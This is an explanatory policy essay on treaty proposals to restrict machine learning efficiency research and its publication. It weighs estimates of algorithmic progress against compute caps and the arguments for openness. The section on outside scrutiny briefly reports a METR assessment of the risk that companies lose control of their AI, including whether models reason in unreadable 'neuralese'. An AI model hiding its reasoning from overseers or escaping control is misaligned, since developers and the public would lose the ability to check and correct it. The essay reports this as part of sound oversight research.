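# Prohibiting the publication of machine learning algorithms and efficiency research

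## Algorithmic efficiency and how machine learning research is published

Efficiency research in machine learning aims to train and run AI models with less computation. University and company researchers publish a great deal of it, and developers everywhere build on it. Some people who fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, want governments to prohibit part of this work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, presents a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and outlaws research that advances toward ASI. Opponents want to keep such research open, and others would control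 a narrower part of it. Much of the disagreement depends on how fast better algorithms reduce the computation AI needs, and on how new ideas reach the people who use them.

### What goes into a model

A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training material well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to progress. Compute is the arithmetic chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest training runs have probably now used more than 10^26 FLOP. Data is the text and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn compute and data into a working model.

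An algorithmic advance can come at any of three stages. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The best-known advance at this stage is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It displaced older designs such as the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. Most advances are smaller. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. They include ways of splitting text into pieces, ways of sharing work among chips, and FlashAttention, which computes the same result as earlier code but makes better use of the chip's memory.

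In the next stage, post-training, developers turn the finished predictor into something useful. The clearest example is reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its working. One analysis listed on *AI software progress*, a page kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, found that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

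Inference means running a trained model. A company can get more from the same weights by sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and only hard ones to an expensive model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) treats this routing, and tuning how long a model reasons, as sources of performance separate from training.

### Effective compute

Researchers put compute and algorithms on one scale by asking how much extra compute a better algorithm is worth. If a new method reaches the old result with half the arithmetic, it has in effect doubled the developer's budget. Effective compute is therefore

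E = C × A(t)

where C is the training compute and A(t) is the efficiency of the algorithms at time t, relative to a base year in which A equals 1.

Suppose that efficiency grows by a factor g each year, so that A(t) = g^t. A developer who trained a model with C operations in the base year had effective compute E = C. To match that model t years later, a developer needs some smaller amount C′ for which C′ × g^t = C, and so

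C′ = C / g^t.

At g = 3, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train takes a third of that after one year and a twenty-seventh after three. This is why a compute cap, a legal limit on training compute, permits more capable models every year unless someone lowers it. By the same formula, a developer whose compute budget stays the same gains a factor of g in effective compute each year. Budgets have also grown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest runs at about 4x a year over the last decade and, with algorithmic improvements included, conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year.

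### The 2024 measurement

Nobody can observe A(t) directly. Most later writers start from the estimate in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, amount of training data, publication date, and loss on a few old collections of English text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

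They began from a known regularity, a scaling law, which relates the loss L to the number of weights N and the amount of data D:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β.

L₀ is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model's size (N) and its dataset's size (D) grow. The paper then let N and D count for more each year, at constant exponential rates, and estimated which rates best fitted the record. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates for N and D add up to a growth rate for effective compute. The paper compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it.

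In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year, usually rounded up to 3x when cited. The interval corresponds to roughly 2x to 6x a year, the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives.

The transformer alone was equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, though the uncertainty interval ran from 3x to 46x. Growth in physical compute contributed more than better algorithms did. The researchers extrapolated that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They warned against relying on the 22,000 figure because their data showed no single-step gain even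 half that large. Their method could not separate improvements in algorithms from improvements in data, and it excluded post-training.

### Why later estimates run from 1x to 60x

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the old text collections with 38 modern benchmarks. They fitted a single capability score to each of 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they needed to know how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. They had enough data to estimate this for only three families of models, all of them Meta's. The average across the three implied algorithmic progress of 6x a year, but the estimates for individual families, including their error margins, ranged from 1x to 50x. Llama 3.1 was the outlier. Extra compute seemed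 to add little capability in that family, so the estimate based on it attributed more of the field's improvement to algorithms. The researchers said they did not know why, and they trusted that family's figure less.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gave a still higher estimate the same month. It measures how quickly other developers can match a capability once somebody has reached it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a composite index and, for each score, fitted a line through the models that had set a new low in training compute. The median slope was 16x a year, and a mean weighted by his own judgment of each line was about 60x. The slopes ranged from about 2x to almost 30,000x a year, and several lines were based on a handful of models. For the following year, Scher expected 20x, with an 80% interval of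 2x to 200x, which reflects his view better than the title does.

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. A follower already knows that the advance is possible, and can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but someone must first have trained the large one.

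In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that the result depended on two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a mean of 44x and a median of 16x, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3x was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

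The table applies C / g^t, at each rate, to a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. The results are not forecasts, because nobody has shown that any of these rates holds at every scale.

| Annual factor g | Source | Halving time | Compute for the same capability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
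| 16x | MIRI, median | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 8,000 over three years. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports only the range, 3x to 60x.

Some other estimates cluster near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They agree less than they appear to, because they do not all measure the same thing. The 8 months is the 2024 figure for pre-training. The 7½ months comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks how fast the price of running open models at a given benchmark score falls and, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, estimates progress of about 3x a year for inference. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency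 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled that inference estimate with three for training and got a central rate equivalent to about 2.5x a year, but noted that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

Another problem is that A(t) assumes a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and experiments suggest otherwise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to the scale of large training runs in 2023, the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and data accounts for most of the rest. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from developers training a few published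 ideas at ever larger scale. However, the experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation runs to 10^23. Hans Gundlach, the paper's first author, later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress was only about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho discusses most of these difficulties, including some in his own papers, and suspects that better data accounts for more of the gain than better algorithms do. His best guess for the gain across all of training is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It seems safe to conclude from the evidence that efficiency improves several-fold a year, but any argument for or against a ban that depends on a particular number is much weaker.

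### How results become public

Machine learning researchers usually publish a result first as a preprint, a paper posted on a public server before peer review. Most of the field uses arXiv, where a paper can go online within days. Many researchers then submit the same work to a conference, because the leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) have the prestige that journals have in other sciences. The main track of NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and accepted about a quarter. The preprint may have been online for months by the time reviewers decide, so a rejection does little to stop people from reading about the method.

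Authors often post their code separately from the paper, on a repository such as GitHub, so developers can run a method without working it out again. Companies also publish technical reports when they release a model, and some are detailed enough to build from. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training at length, and he could follow the citations back to the original papers. Of the 17 innovations he cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five and the other 12 came from outside the company. The true share from outside may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work first.

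Reports on closed models disclose much less. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that, among smaller ones, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. A(t) therefore differs between developers, because each combines published methods with methods it keeps private.

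### Four kinds of restriction

People who argue about "banning AI research" often have different measures in mind. For example, a company researcher might think of a training method that would halve the compute a model needs.

A ban on research would forbid a researcher from running experiments to make algorithms more efficient. If the ban holds, no one's algorithms improve through such experiments, including her employer's. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues centers on this kind of ban. It would prohibit dangerous research by law and check compliance through means such as interviews and whistleblowers. Methods that have already been published would remain public.

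Under a publication ban, a researcher can still develop a new method but cannot disclose it. Her employer can use the method to train its next model, while competitors, universities and outside safety researchers don't have access to it. A competitor that discovers the same method independently can't publish it either.

Classification makes the method a state secret. The government decides who may have access to it, as it does with the design of nuclear weapons, and people with clearance may keep developing it. The research can even speed up if the state funds it. The researcher's duty of secrecy covers private conversation and the files on her laptop as well as publication.

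A company may withhold a method without any law requiring it, because it decides that the method is worth more as a trade secret or is too dangerous to share. It can later change its mind. A university group is still free to find the same method and post it immediately, and an employee who moves to a competitor takes at least some of the know-how with them.

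## What the treaty drafts would restrict, and their authors' reasons

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year, because algorithms keep improving. Some treaty drafts against superintelligence would therefore lower the cap as algorithms improve, and others would also stop researchers from improving the algorithms. All the drafts are private proposals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

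### The training limits behind the research ban

Their agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. The inspectors also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. If someone discovered a new training method despite the research ban, developers could not legally use it in runs of this size until it was added to the list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

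A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download. A treaty can forbid people to modify these models heavily, though it cannot recall them.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is well below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs have probably exceeded the cap a hundredfold. The drafters chose this limit because they expect models trained at that scale with mid-2025 algorithms not to be dangerous, and because they wanted to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

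The agreement would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would take 7.3 days to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10^24.

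These times assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and do useful work at half their theoretical capacity, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second, so 16 of them at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10^16. With 16-bit numbers, the usual format for much training, the times double to about two weeks and four years.

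### Article VIII of the MIRI agreement

Article VIII deals with research. It applies only to work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, and it lists four categories:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop such systems;
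- decentralized training methods that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the training thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three protect the hardware limits. Decentralized training means training one model on chips spread over many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to need monitoring, could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost nothing to slow connections. Joining them would already violate the agreement, but inspectors would struggle to notice. Better chips would also make detection harder, because a data center that does the same work with less electricity is easier to hide.

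Research on a specific application is exempt if it does not advance general capabilities. The drafters name medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks, and want governments to encourage such work. A project's purpose alone does not exempt it. A chemist may train a model on protein data with known methods, but if she invents a training method that would also make chatbots far cheaper to train, the article could still restrict that method. Many real projects are harder to classify.

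A Research Controls division would divide restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring and review, and prohibited research, which nobody may conduct. Article VIII does not assign any of its four categories to either class. A researcher working on a new optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights, might conclude from the text that her work is restricted, but she couldn't tell whether she may continue.

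The ban on publication, in paragraph 4, applies only to banned research. States must not assist, encourage or share such research, and the paragraph's examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. Controlled research must be open to the division's reviewers, but the article does not forbid researchers to publish it.

Paragraph 4 binds states, so it would apply to professors and companies through national law. Each state must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from conducting banned research, and Article IX, on verification, requires it to set penalties. The drafters say the list of forbidden kinds of help is long so that it covers projects divided among countries. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and each of the three states would be responsible for its part.

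The boundary of restricted research could also change. Every member state would send a representative to the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories and revise the definitions. The division would also answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, though Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto, would oversee changes to the boundary. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body, could move the boundary immediately, including by banning research that had been legal. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

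The treaty text is narrower than what the drafters say they need. Article VIII refers to significant or dramatic gains, but the drafters write in their commentary that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including work on pre-training, post-training and inference. The difference is considerable if ordinary progress comes largely from small steps. Twenty improvements of 6% each compound to slightly more than 3x, roughly a year's progress on the usual estimate, and no one would call any of them dramatic. Read literally, the article would allow them, while the scope described in the commentary would cover much of what machine learning researchers publish.

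The drafters have not narrowed the proposal since. MIRI's later summary quotes the same wording. The shorter version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 repeats the argument for restricting research but omits the treaty's articles, which are in the longer paper.

### The broader draft on the book's website

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Much of the draft matches the MIRI agreement, including the 10^24 cap, the limit of 16 H100s and the ban on funding, teaching or publishing banned research, but the draft's Article VIII restricts considerably more than the agreement does.

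In this version, restricted research includes any improvement, however small, to the methods used to create frontier models that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. In the draft, these methods include network architectures, optimizers, ways of splitting text into pieces, the selection and generation of training data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. A new optimizer that saved 2% of the compute would qualify. The definition leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's weights, such as better prompts. The MIRI agreement contains nearly the same definition, but its Article VIII does not refer to that definition.

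Any research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning is also restricted, whether or not it seems likely to lead to ASI. That would include symbolic AI, in which a program draws conclusions from rules that people have written. The MIRI agreement covers such work only if it would materially advance progress toward ASI. Its commentary lists connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring), brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and symbolic AI as fields that might later meet this test.

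The drafters avoid definitions tied to current practice because they worry that if a treaty mentioned only machine learning, researchers would develop something that did not technically count as machine learning and use it to continue toward superintelligence. A note to *Article VIII* on the book's website adds that AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, does not fit neatly into the modern sequence of pre-training, post-training and inference. The drawback of avoiding such definitions is that the article also covers work with no visible connection to the danger.

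Article VIII of the book's draft has no exemption for applications. Article IV allows two-thirds of the governing council to authorize training for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but that authorization would not cover research into new methods for those models. This draft, too, leaves for later the decision whether to ban restricted research or only control it. A council of 15 states would approve changes to the boundary of restricted research, by majority if it could not reach consensus. The drafters offer the whole text as an illustration, acknowledge that they are not policymakers, and describe their thresholds as guesses.

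### A treaty that lowers the cap instead

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would not restrict research. No article forbids anyone to make or publish an "algorithmic improvement", which the treaty defines as an advance in algorithms, architectures or techniques that either improves AI capabilities or reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI. This definition is about as broad as the category in the book's draft, but the term does not appear again in the treaty's articles.

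Miotti's treaty treats algorithmic progress only as a reason to revise its compute thresholds. It would prohibit systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, and require states to regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. It would also ban human-level AI and ASI, however little compute they take. States would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, because dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. Any state could add its own rules.

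To keep the most capable permitted model from improving, the states would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms advanced. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and to 10^21, the original Danger Threshold, after 6.3 years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the cap would have to reach 10^21 after 3.9 years. The states would have to base these cuts on a rate that researchers cannot yet measure well.

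| | MIRI agreement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or cheaper training of general AI | Restricted if the gain is significant or dramatic | Restricted whatever the size of the gain | No restriction on research |
| Paradigms beyond machine learning | Restricted if the work materially advances toward ASI | Restricted in every case | No restriction on research |
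| Exemption for applications | Yes, unless the work advances general capabilities | None in Article VIII | None needed |
| Publication | Forbidden for banned research | Forbidden for banned research | No rule |
| Control over later changes | The United States and China, each with a veto | A council of 15 states, by majority | Yearly conferences and a future agency, for thresholds only |

### The case for restricting research as well

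The MIRI agreement also allows its governing bodies to lower the thresholds, but its drafters, Scher and colleagues, do not think this is enough. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about proposing them. They say restrictions are needed because AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, it will continue to improve through the other. They hope the restriction can be narrow and do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be somewhat broad within the field. They base their case on three risks: steady progress, sudden jumps and new paradigms.

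#### Steady erosion

The calculation uses the 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller chip clusters to prevent unsupervised access to that capability. A limit of 16 H100s today would have to fall to about five after a year and to one after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers after roughly 3.5 to 4.6 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible.

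The same formula shows how long the training thresholds last. If a capability needs C₀ operations now and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the requirement falls to C₁ after

T = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(g) years.

10^24 FLOP is 100 times 10^22 FLOP. T is therefore about 4.2 years if training efficiency improves 3x a year, and about 2.6 years if it improves 6x a year. After that, anyone could train a model to the capability level that the cap initially permits, without approval and in about a week on 16 H100s. The table tracks that capability level year by year.

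| Years of progress | Compute needed at 3x a year | Time on 16 H100s | Compute needed at 6x a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 7.7 × 10^20 | 14 hours |
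| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2 hours |

The drafters do not think a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous today, so the times in the table are not estimates of when a catastrophe would happen. A more worrying case is a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs. If efficiency improves 3x a year, that capability would fit under the cap after 4.2 years and below the Monitored Threshold after 8.4. At 6x, the times are 2.6 and 5.1 years.

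Part of the drafters' safety margin may already be gone. If algorithms improved at 3x a year from August 2025 to October 2026, a developer who stayed just under the cap could now match a model trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. Scher and colleagues warned that models trained at the cap could be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

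These figures all assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate, and that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. The second assumption is doubtful, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. If other advances behave the same way, a developer limited to 16 H100s would gain less from them than the table implies. The times also assume that chips get no faster, which depends on the agreement's ban on better chips.

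Another assumption is that researchers would keep finding improvements at the old rate under a compute cap. The 3x estimate comes from a decade in which training compute grew enormously and researchers could test ideas at ever larger scale. Under the agreement, no one could test an idea in a run above 10^24 FLOP. That limit alone might slow progress, which would leave less for the research ban to prevent. Better data also contributed to the measured gains, and it's unclear how much of that contribution Article VIII of the MIRI agreement would stop.

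These doubts matter less the longer the halt lasts. At 1.6x a year, the estimate Gundlach obtained with data and model size held fixed, the compute requirement would take almost ten years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. At 16x a year, the median Scher found for developers catching up with a known capability, it would take 1.7 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think making ASI safe may take that long. Over decades, any of these rates would make a fixed cap ineffective. Over five years, the lowest rate would reduce a requirement of 10^24 FLOP to about 10^23, still roughly ten times the Monitored Threshold.

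The argument would fail if algorithms were already near their limit, but the drafters think there is a lot of room for improvement. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests to the drafters that much more data-efficient algorithms are possible. This is evidence that better algorithms exist, but not that anyone will find them soon.

#### Sudden jumps

Progress can be much faster than average in some years. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would lower a requirement of 10^24 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^23 and cut the time on 16 H100s from two years to about 100 days. Getting from the cap to the Monitored Threshold in one step would take a 100-fold advance, which is more than even the upper end of the uncertainty interval for the transformer, 46-fold.

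Adding such jumps to the 3x average would be a mistake, since the data behind it already include the transformer. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about the lack of warning. If progress ran at exactly 3x a year, officials could see the agreement weakening and lower its thresholds in time, but they might learn of a sudden advance only after people had begun to use it.

The transformer is an imperfect example of a surprise, since its advantage seems to have grown over several years as developers trained larger models. The drafters' worry is more convincing for post-training and inference, which they also mention. Dozens of models trained above the cap already exist, many on computers that inspectors will never find. A new method that got much more capability out of these models using less than 10^22 FLOP would require neither a large cluster nor anyone's approval. The 2024 estimate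 excludes post-training, so it doesn't measure how likely this is.

#### New paradigms

The third risk Scher and colleagues identify is that researchers find a way to build AI without deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that today's systems rely on. They expect that other paradigms would probably need far less compute, and they concede that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. Nearly all of the agreement's other provisions rely on inspectors counting chips, monitoring their use and controlling who can buy them. If someone could build ASI on a few ordinary computers, those measures would accomplish little, and the restriction on research would be almost the only useful provision left.

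They offer less evidence here than for the other two risks, and they do not identify a rival approach that is close to working or estimate how much compute one would need. The argument depends on how bad the outcome would be, which is perhaps why the two drafts differ so much on this point. Someone who thinks that even a small chance of human extinction justifies the restriction will prefer the book's version, which covers all such research. The MIRI agreement would restrict it only once a paradigm seems likely to lead to ASI, and the parties might notice too late.

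#### The timing, and the place of publication

The drafters also argue against waiting. Once AI systems can do much of AI research themselves, banning human research is no longer enough, because anyone who runs an existing model might use it to find better algorithms. Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues describe as more invasive. As of August 2025, the drafters did not think existing systems were obviously capable enough for this. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that further progress could make it inadequate.

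All three risks are arguments against doing the research, and only indirectly against publishing it. The drafters say little about publication itself. They mention the need to cover projects divided among countries, and they give the practical reason that governments could start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A laboratory that kept a method secret would still weaken the cap, since it could train better models with the same compute. Publication extends that advantage to everyone else, including people with 16 H100s and no research team, who have few other ways to learn about the method.

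## The case for keeping algorithmic research open

Much of the case for openness concerns who should know about better algorithms once someone has found them. Some supporters of openness also want to slow AI down. They agree with Scher and colleagues that governments should forbid some experiments, but they want the research that stays legal to be public.

### Cheap methods for ordinary users

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published freely about their algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom thought the short-term effects would be mostly good. An algorithm is a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. If a method that halves the cost of running a model becomes public, a hospital and a student can both use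 it at almost no extra cost. Bostrom expected the gain from further openness to be small, since so much was already public. Technically skilled people would benefit most directly, while others would benefit through products that rely on the free software.

Over a longer period, openness could weaken the incentive to do research, because a company earns less from a method that its competitors can copy. Bostrom listed several incentives that would survive. Copying takes time, so the inventor still has a head start. Companies also need their own research skills to keep up with others' work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that a developer who chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of a general rule requiring openness was ambiguous.

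People who want to prevent ASI see faster progress itself as the harm. The MIRI agreement's exemption for specific applications would not cover a cheaper way to train general models, even if hospitals benefited from it. Ordinary users would therefore lose something under a ban. The stronger claim that most efficiency gains serve ordinary users is still an assumption, because Bostrom did not estimate how the gains are split between them and frontier developers.

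### Bostrom's worry about the final stage

Bostrom was less favorable to openness in the long term. He considered two problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, and more of them will be close to the leading developer.

Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can finish it and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken while doing so. The same applies if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. With many competitors near the front, at least one is likely to go ahead without safeguards.

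His assessment depended on what developers disclose. He considered openness about scientific ideas and source code the most likely to tighten the race. Sharing code also saves outsiders the work of rebuilding a method, and laboratories that use the same code may have the same flaws. He thought developers should disclose their safety techniques as long as this did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about their goals. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but could also intensify the race.

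If dangerous AI was still far off, ideas published in 2017 would have spread by the final stage of development anyway, so publishing them early did little harm. A project could start open and close later, though it could not then claim that its openness was a reliable promise to share the benefits.

Companies have since moved in the direction Bostrom described, toward less openness, without any law requiring it. He wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work, but reports on today's closed models disclose little about training. It is also harder to argue in 2026 that the final stage is far away. Supporters of openness therefore need an answer to his point about the race. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, has offered one.

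### What outsiders can check

Part of the case for outside scrutiny comes from people who have tried to assess AI companies without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recently produced a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. A METR employee describes the process in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had to justify each question by its connection to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything it had learned. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised considerations it had missed.

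METR asked whether any model reasoned in "neuralese", meaning internal numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. The four participating companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) said theirs did not. METR could ask because it already suspected this danger. If research were open, outsiders could also find dangers they had not thought to ask about.

Commercial secrecy also delays scientific checking. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026), Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

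Supporters of a ban can reply that checking research does not require publishing it. Under the MIRI agreement, official reviewers would examine controlled research, and the METR employee expects outside auditing to be more realistic than full openness. Anyone who understands a training method well enough to find its faults can usually also use it. The reply is convincing for efficiency methods, since an undetected error mostly wastes the developer's own compute, but it is weaker for a company's safety claims, because errors in those can harm other people.

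### The dispute over OpenAI's mathematics

In autumn 2026, OpenAI released mathematical and scientific results in several ways, and researchers argued over each. The results were proofs rather than methods for training AI, and OpenAI did not release the model that produced them.

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. It also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on October 6 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not match. Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because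 they had both documents.

OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts that week but withheld the prompts and the model's name, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) notes. This time some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had released too much. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes AI-written mathematics, called the mass release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* (2026).

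OpenAI changed its approach on October 26, when it announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them. The third was a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who would decide when to release it. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) by Peter Woit of Columbia University, that it had had the written proof since September 9 and had waited for the Lean version, which it finished on October 16.

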